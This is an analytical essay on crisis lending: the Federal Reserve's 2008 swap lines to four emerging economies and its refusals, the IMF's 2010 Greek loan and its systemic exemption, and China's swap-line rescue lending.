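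He also explained why the four should not go to the IMF instead. The Fund could lend at most $250 billion, and $120 billion for these countries would take up nearly half of that. They were also "very reluctant to return to the IMF". Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed, a former trade negotiator, thought that going to the IMF would be beneath the dignity of Singapore's founding leader, Lee Kuan Yew.

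Bernanke had discussed the choice with Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. They agreed that these were the right four countries and that the Fed should probably add no more, "both from an economic perspective and a diplomatic perspective". Officials in both departments had warned that further lines would expose the Fed to more requests and to political pressure.

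That morning Bernanke had also spoken to Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the IMF's managing director. The IMF's Board was due to vote the next day on a new facility for well-run countries, and they agreed to announce the swap lines and the facility together after that vote. Bernanke wanted to "create an impression of cooperation and coordination". The IMF's directors had no say in the swap lines, though Strauss-Kahn knew of the plan before the FOMC voted.

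Edwin Truman, one of Sheets's later co-authors, suggested during the crisis that the Fed lend dollars to the IMF, which could then lend them to emerging economies. Lending through the IMF would have needed explicit authorisation from Congress, but the Fed could lend directly to the four central banks under its existing powers.

### Objections in the meeting

Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed asked how the Fed could lose money. Sheets answered that a central bank would have to refuse to repay after its currency had collapsed, which he thought very unlikely. Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, added that the Fed could take the reserves these countries kept in New York. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed pointed out that a country planning to default would withdraw those first. Sheets conceded that it could, but said it would have to move quickly because no drawing would last longer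 than three months.

Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed asked what reserves were for if countries did not use them in a crisis like this one. Geithner said that selling American bonds during a panic would do harm, and that issuing the world's reserve currency "comes with some burdens". Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, worried that foreign central banks would suddenly sell large amounts of the bonds issued by the agencies that finance American home loans, which would push up borrowing costs for home buyers.

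Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed wanted the Fed to take the borrowers' US Treasury bonds as collateral in place of their own currencies. Kohn thought this would suggest that the Fed did not trust the borrowers, and Fisher called it an insult. Bernanke objected that the Fed would have to renegotiate the whole arrangement, which he hoped to announce with the IMF the next day.

Rosengren went further than Lacker and proposed lending to any country that had enough Treasury bonds at the New York Fed to secure the loan, and sending the others to the IMF. The Fed would then not need criteria that he found "a little difficult to understand". Sheets accepted that such loans would be somewhat safer, but he preferred swaps because they gave the borrowers more flexibility and put them on the same footing as the rich countries. He called it a difficult choice.

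Much of the discussion was about the countries left out. Thomas Hoenig of the Kansas City Fed argued that a list of four would stigmatise other countries and might make a crisis elsewhere more likely. He asked whether the Fed would send Chile to the IMF if it asked next. Lacker said that uncertainty about who might qualify could also do damage, and recalled that economists had made the same complaint about the IMF's rescues in the 1990s. He also asked what Bernanke should tell Congress about how the Fed had decided which countries qualified.

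Sheets replied that investors already regarded these four economies as the largest and best run, so the Fed was "ratifying perceptions rather than creating new ones". Any cutoff would be partly arbitrary, but he saw a wider gap below these four than anywhere else. He thought India, which came next, had a financial system that was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world. Geithner thought the IMF's new facility would solve much of the problem, because countries without a swap line could turn to it instead.

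Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed was the least persuaded. He disliked asking the State Department which countries could have a swap line, and he expected those left out to band together and demand the same treatment. He would have sent even large countries to the IMF first and used the Fed only if it ran out of money. Bernanke said the IMF's resources were nowhere near enough. Plosser answered that nobody yet knew how much countries would need.

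The Swiss National Bank planned to draw on its line to help buy up to $60 billion of assets from a major Swiss bank, and James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed asked whether Brazil could do the same. Sheets said no, since he was not prepared to give the four new borrowers "carte blanche". Bullard asked why not, if they too had banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Sheets said only that the Fed had to set a limit somewhere. His answers undercut his argument for equal treatment, because the new borrowers would get the same kind of contract as Switzerland but much less freedom to use it.

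### The vote

All ten voting members supported the proposal. Plosser gave what he called a "very reluctant" yes, and Stern was also reluctant and wanted to stop at four countries. Of the most persistent critics, only Plosser had a vote. Lacker, Hoenig and Rosengren attended as presidents of regional Reserve Banks, only some of whom vote in any given year.

Rosengren had said during the debate that the four lines sounded like "a done deal", and he was largely right. The staff had negotiated the terms, the Treasury and State Departments had approved the list, and the IMF was expecting an announcement. The FOMC was in a similar position to the IMF's Executive Board when it voted on Mexico's loan in 1995. But governments that object to an IMF loan are represented on the Board, whereas Chile and India had no representative at the Fed's meeting.

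The members changed one part of the plan. Sheets had asked whether the subcommittee might choose additional countries by itself, and Geithner favoured this because such decisions sometimes have to be made quickly. Fisher, Plosser, Stern and Sandra Pianalto of the Cleveland Fed wanted the full committee to decide on new countries, and Bernanke agreed. The subcommittee could still approve drawings by the four countries.

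The Fed published the minutes within weeks but did not release the transcript until early 2014, with the names of some countries that had asked for swap lines still redacted. Kohn later said the choice had put the FOMC in the "uncomfortable" position of judging other countries' policies and the needs of their banks.

### The IMF's new facility and the use of the lines

The IMF's Board approved the Short-Term Liquidity Facility on 29 October. It offered countries with sound policies three-month loans of up to five times their quota, without the usual programme of reforms. Sheets told the FOMC that a week earlier he would have said there was "no way" the IMF could act so fast. He and his co-authors later argued that the IMF moved quickly because it knew the Fed's lines were coming. That is plausible, though they had an obvious interest in making the claim.

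No country ever borrowed from the facility. Sheets and his co-authors attribute this to the stigma of going to the IMF and to the facility's conditions, though these were light. In March 2009 the IMF replaced it with the Flexible Credit Line, which offered more money for longer, and Mexico signed up in April. The FOMC had heard in October 2008 that countries like Mexico no longer saw themselves as the IMF's clients. Mexico's decision suggests that these countries objected more to the terms than to the IMF itself.

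Of the four countries, only Korea made much use of its line, and its borrowing peaked at just over $16 billion in early 2009. Mexico borrowed $3.2 billion in April as a precaution. Brazil and Singapore borrowed nothing.

It is hard to measure how much an unused line helped. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha, as Sheets and colleagues report, found that the cost of insuring the four governments' debt against default fell when the Fed announced the lines. But that cost had already begun to fall, and it also fell, though by less, for other emerging economies. The lines may have reassured investors about emerging economies in general or made little difference to any of them, and price data from around a single announcement cannot show which.

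The evidence for Korea is better because the Bank of Korea lent banks dollars from two sources, the Fed's swap line and its own reserves. Naohiko Baba and Ilhyock Shim found that the loans from the Fed's line eased the shortage in Korea's currency market and the loans from reserves did not. Their explanation is that lending out reserves uses up money that investors count on for the next emergency. A country with $200 billion in reserves that lends its banks $10 billion has $190 billion left, but it still has $200 billion if the $10 billion comes from the Fed. The reserves Korea had built up after 1997 were not enough to calm the market in 2008.

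### The seven refusals

The only refusal the Fed has explained in any detail is Iceland's. Iceland had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion. Sheets told the FOMC that this was 5 to 10 per cent of the country's annual output, but that its banks owed about $170 billion and investors had lost confidence in them. The line would have covered about 1 per cent of what the banks owed, so the staff recommended against it. Iceland also approached the ECB, and by late October it was going through an IMF programme.

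The staff's reasoning about Iceland is partly sound, because a swap line suits banks that are solvent but short of cash, and Iceland's were probably not solvent. But the staff applied the third criterion, whether a line would help, very differently to Iceland and Mexico. They asked whether the dollars would cover Iceland's need, but for Mexico, whose governor did not intend to draw on the line unless conditions worsened, they asked only whether the announcement would reassure investors.

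Sahasrabuddhe counts seven countries that asked and got nothing, and warns that the list may be incomplete. Her figures, with what Sheets and Fisher said on 28 October, allow a rough test of the criteria:

| Country | Output of about $1 trillion | Among the 15 worst dollar shortages | What was said on 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | yes | yes | financial system less developed and less connected |
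| Iceland | no | yes | line too small to restore confidence in its banks |
| Chile | no | yes | "tiny", but Fisher would consider it |
| Turkey | no | yes | no public reason |
| Indonesia | no | no | no public reason |
| Peru | no | no | no public reason |
| Dominican Republic | no | no | no public reason |

Size alone accounts for six of the seven. But the size threshold was not entirely independent of the countries it selected. Sheets told the FOMC that "it just so happens" that Brazil, Mexico and Korea had outputs of around $1 trillion, and that this seemed a reasonable place to draw the line. Singapore's output was far below $1 trillion, but it qualified as a financial centre.

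The criterion of prudent policy distinguishes less well between the countries that received swap lines and those that did not. Brazil and Mexico had higher inflation than India, Chile or Peru. Fisher, who voted for all four lines, called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot".

India is the hardest case to explain. It met the size test, had large reserves and was short of dollars, and American banks had lent more there than in Brazil. Duvvuri Subbarao, governor of India's central bank at the time, later reported that one American reservation was that the rupee could not be freely exchanged for other currencies. Convertibility was not among the three criteria Sheets gave the FOMC. When GAO examined the lines in 2011, it listed several more considerations, including trade with the United States, the borrower's reserves and American banks' exposure.

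The FOMC did not vote on any of the seven refusals at that meeting. Sheets said the staff had already told some countries no and had done "everything we possibly can to discourage" requests. Fed staff might turn down a central bank's request for dollars in a telephone call, whereas the IMF's Board sees a member's loan request once the member has agreed a programme with IMF staff.

Some of the countries found dollars elsewhere. The Bank of Japan provided dollar swaps to India and Indonesia, among others. In 2009, China's central bank began building a network of swap lines in its own currency.

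### American banks, open markets or personal trust

J. Lawrence Broz studied which countries the Fed chose for swap lines across a wide range of rich and poor economies, while Aizenman and Pasricha studied emerging economies only. Both studies found that the Fed was more likely to help countries where American banks had more money at stake. Neither found that trade with the United States raised a country's chances, although the Fed had listed trade among its considerations.

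Self-protection fits what the Fed officials Kohn and Sheets said at the time, when both warned of damage to the American economy. But the statistics include only four emerging economies that got a line, so almost any trait those four shared would seem to explain the choice. American banks also lend most in large economies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of American banks' exposure from that of a country's size. And exposure does not explain why New Zealand, where American banks had little at stake, got a line and India did not.

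Sahasrabuddhe argues that the Fed favoured countries that let money move freely across their borders, a policy the United States wanted. She scored countries from 0 for closed to 1 for fully open and estimated how the score affected the probability of getting a swap line. With the other factors in her model held at their average, a country scoring below 0.2 had about a 3 per cent chance, and a fully open one about 20 per cent. India scored 0.16, Mexico 0.6 and Brazil 0.65.

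Her data support a weaker conclusion than the one she argues for. There is no full list of applicants, so her model counts every country without a line as one the Fed passed over, including those that never asked. Ten of the fourteen lines went to rich economies, which usually have open financial markets, though Chile was fully open and got no line. The model controls for a country's economic weight and inflation but not its income per head, so the apparent effect of openness may partly reflect wealth.

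Sahasrabuddhe accepts that openness was not enough for an emerging economy. She thinks the Fed also wanted partners that had gained influence in international economic bodies and accepted American leadership there. In 2008 Brazil chaired the finance ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large rich and emerging economies, and Korea was due to chair the group in 2010. India, by contrast, was calling for reform of the system. She cites research by Hyoung-kyu Chey, who found that the Fed invited Korea to apply just days after an announcement about the G20 summit and approved the request almost at once.

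The timing has another possible explanation. Bernanke told the FOMC that the danger in emerging economies had grown in the previous few weeks, after Lehman's failure, so the Fed had an economic reason to change its mind in the same month. Nobody mentioned the G20 in the debate on 28 October, but that proves little, because any concern about the G20 would most likely have come up in what Paulson and Rice told Bernanke, which nobody has published. Sahasrabuddhe's claim that diplomacy influenced the list is better supported, since Bernanke said as much.

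Sahasrabuddhe's later book, *Bankers' Trust*, puts more weight on personal relationships. She interviewed Bernanke, Subbarao, Jean-Claude Trichet of the ECB, Mervyn King of the Bank of England, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan, and many of their officials. They described agreements that governors reached by telephone before asking their own institutions. In September 2007, three months before the first line, Bernanke told the FOMC that he and Trichet had discussed one. Paul Tucker of the Bank of England and Kohn discussed possible joint action while walking to a dinner in South Africa. Fed officials told her that their trust in Ortiz had helped Mexico, and she argues that the lack of such ties hurt India.

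Interviews are good evidence of how the lines came about and why the Fed could set them up in days, but weaker evidence of why it chose some countries and not others. People who belonged to a close circle are likely to remember it as important. Governors of big economies also meet one another more often, so the size of their economies may explain both the friendships and the swap lines. King had known Bernanke since the 1980s, when they shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, yet he at first opposed such lending, and Britain did not get a line until September 2008.

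The three explanations may each apply to a different part of the decision. A country's importance to the American economy probably put it on the shortlist, and diplomatic advice helped keep the list at four. Personal trust sped up the arrangements. India's case would best test this, but the Fed has never published a full account of why it refused India's request.

### The permanent lines and the return of the same partners

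Less than four months after the lines closed, Greece's debt crisis had revived the demand for dollars in Europe. On Sunday 9 May 2010, Bernanke convened the FOMC by telephone. He said that Trichet had made "a personal appeal" to reopen the lines and that King and Shirakawa had called that morning with the same request. The Fed reopened lines with the ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of Canada. In November 2011 it cut the extra charge on the loans from one percentage point to half a point.

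When Korea chaired the G20 in 2010, it proposed a permanent network of swap lines that would not depend on one country's goodwill. The Fed preferred to leave open whom it would help next time, and the plan failed. In 2013 the Fed and the five central banks it had helped in 2010 made the lines among themselves permanent. This arrangement did not include Korea, Brazil, Mexico or Singapore.

When the COVID-19 pandemic set off another rush for dollars in March 2020, the Fed made the permanent lines cheaper. On 19 March it reopened temporary lines with the other nine partners from 2008. Brazil, Korea, Mexico, Singapore, Australia and Sweden could each borrow up to $60 billion, and Denmark, Norway and New Zealand up to $30 billion. The Fed added no new countries, so it was still using the list it had chosen in October 2008 and described as temporary. Disputes over who should be on the list resumed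 in 2026.

On 31 March 2020 the Fed announced the FIMA repo facility, for foreign and international monetary authorities. A central bank with an account at the New York Fed can apply to exchange US Treasury bonds for dollars overnight and buy the bonds back the next day, renewing the loan as needed. Rosengren had proposed something very similar in 2008, when his colleagues thought asking for collateral would offend the borrowers. The Fed made the facility permanent in July 2021.

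FIMA makes choosing who gets dollars less of a problem, because a central bank qualifies mainly by owning Treasury bonds and does not have to be large or friendly, although the Fed still has to approve each applicant. It also protects the American bond market, since foreign central banks can raise dollars without selling their bonds. But Baba and Shim found that Korea's swap line helped by adding to the country's reserves, which FIMA does not do. A central bank that has already spent its reserves cannot use FIMA because it has no bonds to exchange.

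## Greece, 2010

On Sunday 9 May 2010, the IMF's Executive Board approved a €30 billion loan to Greece, the largest in the Fund's history. Greece did not qualify under the Fund's rules, because the staff would not certify that its debt was very likely to be sustainable. The vote that approved the loan also changed the rule. Few directors understood this until a colleague pointed it out during the meeting.

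### The test adopted in 2002

Until 2002 the Fund could lend above its normal limits in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase it had deliberately left undefined. It did so eleven times between 1995 and 2002. One of these loans went to Argentina in 2001, a few months before it defaulted.

*Living with Rules* (Schadler 2016), written for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office by a former deputy director of the Fund's European Department, describes what the Fund wanted from a stricter framework. Private lenders would know in advance when they would have to share the losses, and powerful governments would find it harder to push the Fund into bad loans. IMF staff wrote in 2002 that the loose rules left the Fund "more vulnerable to pressure". John Taylor, who was the US Treasury's under secretary for international affairs at the time, wrote in *Why the IMF's Exceptional Access Framework is So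 Important* (Economics One, 2014) that the purpose was to get away from a "bailout mentality".

Under the new framework a borrower had to meet four criteria:

1. It needed more foreign money than the normal limits allowed.
2. A rigorous analysis showed a high probability that its public debt was sustainable in the medium term.
3. It could expect to borrow from private investors again before it had finished repaying the Fund.
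4. Its programme had a reasonably strong prospect of success, including the political capacity to carry it out.

The second criterion depends heavily on growth. Suppose a government owes 150 per cent of annual output and pays 5 per cent interest. If the economy grows by 2 per cent in money terms, the government needs a budget surplus before interest of about 4.4 per cent of output to stop its debt from rising as a share of output. If the economy instead shrinks by 4 per cent and the budget before interest balances, the debt reaches 164 per cent of output within a year. A country that failed this criterion would normally have to restructure its debt, with creditors accepting less money or later payment, before the Fund lent it an exceptional amount.

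The Board considered making danger to other countries a separate criterion but decided against it. Many directors thought such a criterion would favour large members, whose crises spread more easily, and so breach the Fund's principle of treating members uniformly. The framework also required management to consult the directors early and avoid public statements that prejudged their decision.

### What the staff could not certify

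In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government disclosed that the year's budget deficit would exceed 12.5 per cent of output, more than triple earlier estimates. Investors began to doubt that Greece could repay its debts, which exceeded €300 billion.

European governments argued for months over whether to involve the IMF. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, its managing director, was eager to take part, and told the journalist Paul Blustein that exclusion would have been "lethal" to the Fund (*Laid Low*, 2015). The invitation came in late March 2010. By then the European Commission, the ECB and several euro-area governments had ruled out restructuring Greece's debt, and Greece had accepted this as a condition of European help.

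On 24 April the Greek finance minister, George Papaconstantinou, had breakfast in Washington with Strauss-Kahn, Jean-Claude Trichet of the ECB and Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs. Papaconstantinou recalled their message as "George, do not open this issue". Yet that same spring a few IMF staff were secretly discussing a restructuring with officials from the German and French finance ministries, away from the Fund's headquarters and without the knowledge of Papaconstantinou, Trichet or Rehn.

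The IMF's senior staff were split almost evenly into three groups, according to *Two Key IMF Decisions*, a chapter of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2016 report on the euro crisis. One group thought Greece could manage without restructuring if it acted firmly. The second thought the debt failed the test and that an orderly restructuring was feasible. The third agreed that the debt failed, but thought restructuring was too risky or impossible in the few weeks before a large debt payment in May. The staff settled on saying that the debt was sustainable, but not with a high probability. Schadler doubts that many of them believed this, since most of those she draws on thought the debt was either sustainable or not.

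### How the exemption reached the Board

Under the formula, Greece did not meet the second criterion. The Fund's lawyers said the Board could not make an exception for one country, so management chose to amend the criterion for all countries. The amended criterion would allow an exceptional loan despite doubts about whether a country's debt was sustainable if there was "a high risk of international systemic spillovers". This became known as the systemic exemption.

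The amendment was also a compromise among the staff, since those who doubted that Greece's debt was sustainable could record their doubts and still support the loan. The Independent Evaluation Office and Schadler found no sign that European governments had asked for the change, and many of the officials interviewed barely knew the criteria existed. The Europeans had ruled out the one solution that would have satisfied the rule, and the Fund's management then changed the rule.

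*The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis* (De Las Casas 2016), another paper for the evaluators, describes what the directors knew. In mid-April a staff note told them that Greece could meet all four criteria if it carried out a strong programme. When they asked about restructuring at an informal meeting, staff answered that it had never been under consideration. Several directors repeatedly asked how much the Fund would lend, but management told them only on 2 May, just before it and the euro-area finance ministers announced the figure. In its announcement that day, the IMF justified the amount partly by the risk of spillover to other countries, which its rules did not yet recognise as a justification.

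Management had been considering ways to amend the criterion since at least the end of April. A staff member pointed out internally that they could do it "quietly" by putting the change in the report on Greece. The directors received that report on 5 and 6 May, although loan papers normally reach them two weeks before a meeting. The change took up a few sentences in the routine assessment of the criteria, and the last sentence made the same approach available in similar cases.

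One senior official told the evaluators that he had seen the criteria as "bureaucratic rules" that should not stop anyone from putting out a fire. But the staff and management had time to debate the amendment among themselves, so urgency cannot explain why they did not tell the directors about it.

### The meeting of 9 May

The IMF's loan came to 3,212 per cent of Greece's quota, according to its staff report. The previous record was Korea's loan in 1997, at about 1,940 per cent, and the normal limit in 2010 was 600 per cent in total. The euro-area countries added €80 billion, and Greece was to draw €3 from the Fund for every €8 from them.

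The fullest account of the discussion is a confidential IMF memorandum written the next day, which Equipo Nizkor's *Minutes of the IMF board meeting on the Greek Bailout* (2010) reproduces. It is a summary, not the official minutes, but Schadler's quotations from the minutes agree with it on the main points. It attributes these objections to individual directors, most of whom also spoke for other countries:

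| Objection | Directors |
|---|---|
| Greece and Europe had asked for help too late | Australia, Canada, China, Russia, Switzerland |
| The growth forecasts were too optimistic | China, Switzerland |
| The programme's risks were "immense" | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Russia |
| Private creditors should share the losses | Argentina, Brazil, India, Russia, Switzerland |
| The staff had changed the criterion without prior approval | Switzerland, supported by Australia, Brazil, Iran |

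The Swiss director, René Weber, warned that growth even slightly below the forecast would make the debt unsustainable, according to Agence Europe's *IMF makes more comments on first Greek bailout* (2013). The Brazilian director said the programme might amount to a bailout of Greece's private bondholders, "mainly European financial institutions".

Some directors asked whether the criteria were only guidance, in which case they could approve the loan without changing the rule. The Fund's general counsel replied that the criteria were binding, and that approving the loan would also mean approving the amendment. No director voted against the loan or abstained. One later said he had felt "cornered". Brazil supported the loan but warned that this "should not be taken to mean that we will support it in the future" (ForexLive, *Secret IMF docs show just how close Europe came to collapse*, 2013).

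Six European directors, including those from Germany and France, supported the loan in a joint statement. The staff said the Greek government had ruled out restructuring. John Lipsky, the Fund's second-in-command, said 90 per cent of the bonds lacked clauses that let a majority of holders accept a deal on behalf of all. The German, French and Dutch directors said their countries' banks had promised to broadly maintain lending to Greece. The banks broke those promises, according to The Press Project's *IMF leak*, a Greek news report. The evaluators found that private creditors used the rescue to reduce their holdings.

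The United States played a smaller part than it had in Mexico or Korea. Its director at the Fund called the Europeans' communication "piecemeal" and raised the order of repayment, and staff confirmed that Greece would have to repay the Fund before the European governments. By supporting the loan, the United States therefore shared the risk, but any losses would fall first on the European governments.

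The euro-area countries held about a third of the IMF's votes, too few to pass the loan alone. But directors almost never reject a programme that management has negotiated, and that Sunday the alternative appeared to be a Greek default within days.

### A company in Luxembourg and a treaty outside EU law

While the Board met in Washington, European Union (EU) finance ministers held late-night talks in Brussels, according to SBS's *IMF approves €30b fund*. They agreed to create a rescue fund for other euro-area countries. This was awkward because the EU's treaties bar the Union and its member states from taking on another member's debts. The first Greek loan had got round this with separate loans from each government, which the Commission pooled.

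The new fund, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), was a limited company owned by the euro-area governments and registered in Luxembourg in June 2010. It sold bonds that those governments guaranteed and lent the proceeds to countries in trouble. The governments could set up a company without a treaty amendment, which all 27 EU members would have had to ratify. They also did not need the EU's budget or guarantees from countries outside the euro, such as Britain. National parliaments still had to approve the guarantees.

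The euro-area countries replaced the company with a permanent institution, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), under a treaty they signed in February 2012. The treaty was outside EU law and could take effect once countries providing 90 per cent of the capital had ratified it, so no small country could hold it up. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged it in court. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the treaty was compatible with the EU's ban on taking on other members' debts. The court reasoned that a borrower under strict conditions remains responsible for its own debts.

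The ESM normally grants loans by unanimity. If the Commission and the ECB both conclude that delay would threaten the euro area, 85 per cent of the votes cast is enough. Germany, France and Italy each hold more than 15 per cent, so each keeps a veto even in an emergency. The rule still favours the large members, but the small ones could read it before they signed the treaty. The IMF's directors had two days to review the Greek loan documents and had to find the sentence that changed the Fund's lending rule themselves.

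The ESM treaty also assigned work to the IMF. A country asking the ESM for money was expected to ask the Fund too, and the Fund was expected to help assess its debt. IMF staff commented on a draft of the treaty, but nobody brought it to the Board. Under the EFSF loan contracts, if Greece, Ireland or Portugal repaid the Fund early, it had to repay the Europeans early in proportion. This limited how soon the Fund's money came back, and the directors never discussed it.

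### No time and no firewall

Siddharth Tiwari, secretary of the Executive Board in 2010, defended the loan in Daily FT's *Technocrats in crisis*, saying that the Fund could not have stayed out "with Europe hanging in the balance". Lehman Brothers had failed only twenty months earlier. Europe had no fund ready to protect Portugal, Ireland or Spain if a Greek restructuring made investors flee those countries' bonds too. The debt lawyers Lee Buchheit and Mitu Gulati published a restructuring plan two days before the Board met, but estimated that it would take five to six months.

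These are good reasons for the Fund to have lent something in May, but they do not show that it had to lend €30 billion. According to the evaluators, it could have lent within its normal limits and left more to the Europeans. At 600 per cent of quota, it would have lent about €5.6 billion over the life of the programme, and euro-area governments would have had to find another €24 billion or so. The Fund could also have asked banks to delay collecting what Greece owed them while it negotiated. The Board never discussed either option.

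The evidence on contagion was not strong either. In December 2009 Fund staff had estimated the effects of Greece defaulting on 80 per cent of its foreign debts and creditors recovering nothing. Schadler found no analysis of an orderly restructuring, or of the opposite danger, that a rescue would lead investors to expect a restructuring anyway and sell first. At least two large banks had approached governments and the Fund with proposals to accept later payment or lower interest.

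The defence is weaker still for the period after the summer of 2010, when Europe had a rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility. IMF staff did not substantially cut their growth forecasts for eighteen months. By July 2011 they thought the direct effects of a restructuring could be manageable with safeguards, but private creditors did not take losses until March 2012.

The delay changed who bore those losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country owes private creditors €300 billion and can afford to owe €200 billion. If it restructures at once, each creditor loses a third. If official lenders first provide €100 billion to pay the bonds that fall due, the country still owes €300 billion, but only €200 billion of it to private creditors. The creditors already repaid lose nothing, and if the official lenders insist on full repayment, the remaining private creditors lose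 half.

The effect on Greece itself is harder to measure. By Schadler's figures, output in 2012 was 17.8 per cent below its 2009 level, whereas the programme had forecast a fall of 5.5 per cent. Debt was 177 per cent of output in 2014, even after the restructuring. The IMF's own review, *Greece* (2013), criticised undue delays in restructuring and judged that the failure to deal with the debt at the start had probably deepened the slump. Rehn disputed the IMF's account. He said he did not recall Strauss-Kahn proposing an early restructuring, but did recall Christine Lagarde, then the French finance minister, opposing it.

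An early restructuring would not have spared Greece severe cuts. In 2009 the government spent about 10 per cent of output more than it collected, even before interest payments, and nobody would lend it the difference for long. Greece also could not devalue because it had no currency of its own. Restructuring would have allowed slower cuts and put more of the rescue money into Greek banks and less into repaying bondholders, so the finding that delay increased Greece's losses is probably right, but the delay accounts for only part of the slump. One participant in the Board meeting told Talley (2014) that the bailout was "not a program for Greece, but for the euro zone itself".

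### Ireland, Portugal and the repeal

Several directors had asked on 9 May to return to the amendment soon, but the Board did not discuss it for three years. In the meantime the Fund used the exemption again to lend €22.5 billion to Ireland in December 2010 (2,322 per cent of its quota) and €26 billion to Portugal in May 2011 (2,306 per cent).

In Ireland, IMF staff wanted holders of the failed banks' senior bonds to bear losses. The Fund, the Commission and the ECB dropped the idea after a conference call among the G7 finance ministers, the ECB's president and the Fund's managing director, before the Fund's Board had discussed it. The Fund even invoked the exemption for a second Greek loan in March 2012, after Greece's private creditors had agreed to a restructuring.

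The Board removed the exemption in January 2016. The staff now argued that the exemption let borrowers put off necessary measures, endangered the Fund's money, pushed private creditors further back in the queue for repayment and encouraged reckless lending. They also doubted that it limited contagion, since investors were worried about the debt, which it did not reduce.

The 2016 rule still allows exceptional loans to countries in Greece's position, whose debt is sustainable but not with high probability. Money from other lenders must then make the debt more sustainable and better protect the Fund. Under that rule, the Europeans would probably have had to lend to Greece on much easier terms in 2010 or let it restructure its debt.

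When the Board discussed the evaluators' report that July, most directors thought the existing checks and balances were adequate, according to the IMF's *The Chairman's Summing Up* (2016). They had some reason to think so, because de Las Casas found that management had followed the letter of the consultation rules throughout the Greek case. The new criterion has the same legal standing as the old one, and a majority of the votes cast can amend it during a crisis.

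## China's rescue lending since 2009

Like the United States and its allies, China rescues other countries without the IMF's procedure. Since 2009 its central bank, the People's Bank of China, has signed swap agreements with more than 40 foreign monetary authorities, according to Benn Steil's *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*, a database at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Seventeen countries have borrowed under these agreements, thirteen of them to prop up their reserves. Chinese state banks have lent tens of billions of dollars more to governments in the same position. The IMF's directors do not vote on these loans, and researchers have had to reconstruct most of the amounts from the borrowers' accounts.

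### Lines and drawings

China's swap lines work like the Federal Reserve's, with yuan in place of dollars. The State Council, China's cabinet, describes them as support for trade and investment, and some drawings fit that description. In 2014, for example, the People's Bank of China drew 400 million won, about $400,000, so that a Chinese bank could finance imports from Korea.

The People's Bank of China's *Status of Bilateral Local Currency Swap Agreements* (2025) lists swap lines with 32 partners, worth 4.5 trillion yuan (more than $600 billion) in total, as of 30 September 2025. Foreign central banks had drawn 79.3 billion yuan (about $11 billion), less than 2 per cent of the total. About two thirds of the total is available to rich economies such as Hong Kong, Korea, the euro area and Britain, which are unlikely to need emergency yuan. Nine of the thirteen countries that borrowed in distress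 are still on the list, with lines totalling 409 billion yuan.

A drawing usually has a term of three to twelve months, but the People's Bank often renews it when it falls due. Drawings last three and a half years on average, according to *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks and colleagues, 2023). The few borrowers that publish their terms pay interest based on Shibor, the rate at which banks in Shanghai lend to one another. Argentina pays four percentage points above Shibor, Turkey and Mongolia pay two, and Korea pays no margin.

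### Counting the loans

The People's Bank publishes total drawings but does not break them down by country. Horn and colleagues therefore went through the annual reports and financial statements of every central bank with a Chinese line, in English and in local languages, and added press releases and news reports. Their results closely matched the balance of payments statistics of the large borrowers. For state banks' loans, they used a database of Chinese lending from AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a US university. They kept only loans that let a government repay old debts, cover its general budget or build up reserves.

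"China as an International Lender of Last Resort" finds 128 rescue operations in 22 countries between 2000 and 2021, worth $240 billion. Swap drawings made up $170 billion of this, and the rest was loans from state banks and advance payments from state oil companies. Most of the operations were renewals. A borrower that takes $1 billion and renews it four times adds $5 billion to the total, though it never has more than $1 billion to spend. Without renewals, the total falls to roughly $100 billion. China's lending since 2016 equals about 34 per cent of the IMF's rescue commitments with renewals and about 10 per cent without. The lower figure is fairer because an IMF loan runs for years and needs no annual renewal.

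Some of the money counted as drawn may not have been available to spend. Horn and colleagues put Argentina's swap debt at $20.4 billion at the end of 2021, about the value of its whole 130 billion yuan line at the time. Argentina's central bank reports the full line among its reserves but can spend only the part it has activated. That part fell from 21 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to roughly 7 billion a year later, according to bne IntelliNews. An earlier edition of the swaps tracker, by Steil, Harding and Zucker, put all outstanding drawings at close to $33 billion in 2023, three times the People's Bank of China's figure for September 2025. Some of that fall reflects repayments, but some may come from different counting methods.

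### Who borrowed, and at what price

Four of the seventeen countries that drew on their lines (Korea, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) showed no sign of trouble. The other thirteen generally had poor credit ratings and low reserves. Four of the smaller borrowers give an idea of the state they were in:

| Borrower | First known drawing | Amount | Reserves, in months of imports | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
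| Belarus | 2015 | $154 million | 1.4 | default on dollar bonds, July 2022 |
| Suriname | 2015 | $150 million | 1.9 | default, November 2020 |
| Laos | June 2020 | $300 million | 1.5 | sale of much of its electricity grid to a Chinese state company, September 2020 |
| Sri Lanka | December 2021 | $1.5 billion | 1.5 | default, April 2022 |

Laos could have turned to the Chiang Mai arrangement, the regional pool of swap lines that China had helped to build after the Asian crisis. By then the pool stood at $240 billion, and members could draw 30 per cent of their share without an IMF programme. No member has ever used it. In practice, China's own lines bypass both the regional pool and the IMF.

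The share of China's overseas lending that was to countries in distress rose from less than 5 per cent in 2010 to 60 per cent in 2022, according to AidData. Almost all the rescue loans went to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and investment abroad, and most of the recipients owed Chinese banks large sums. Belarus, for example, had to pay Chinese creditors $953 million in 2019, and its reserves covered two months of imports. On 16 December the China Development Bank, a state bank, lent it $500 million and expressly allowed it to use the money to repay existing debts. Belarus received the full amount four days later.

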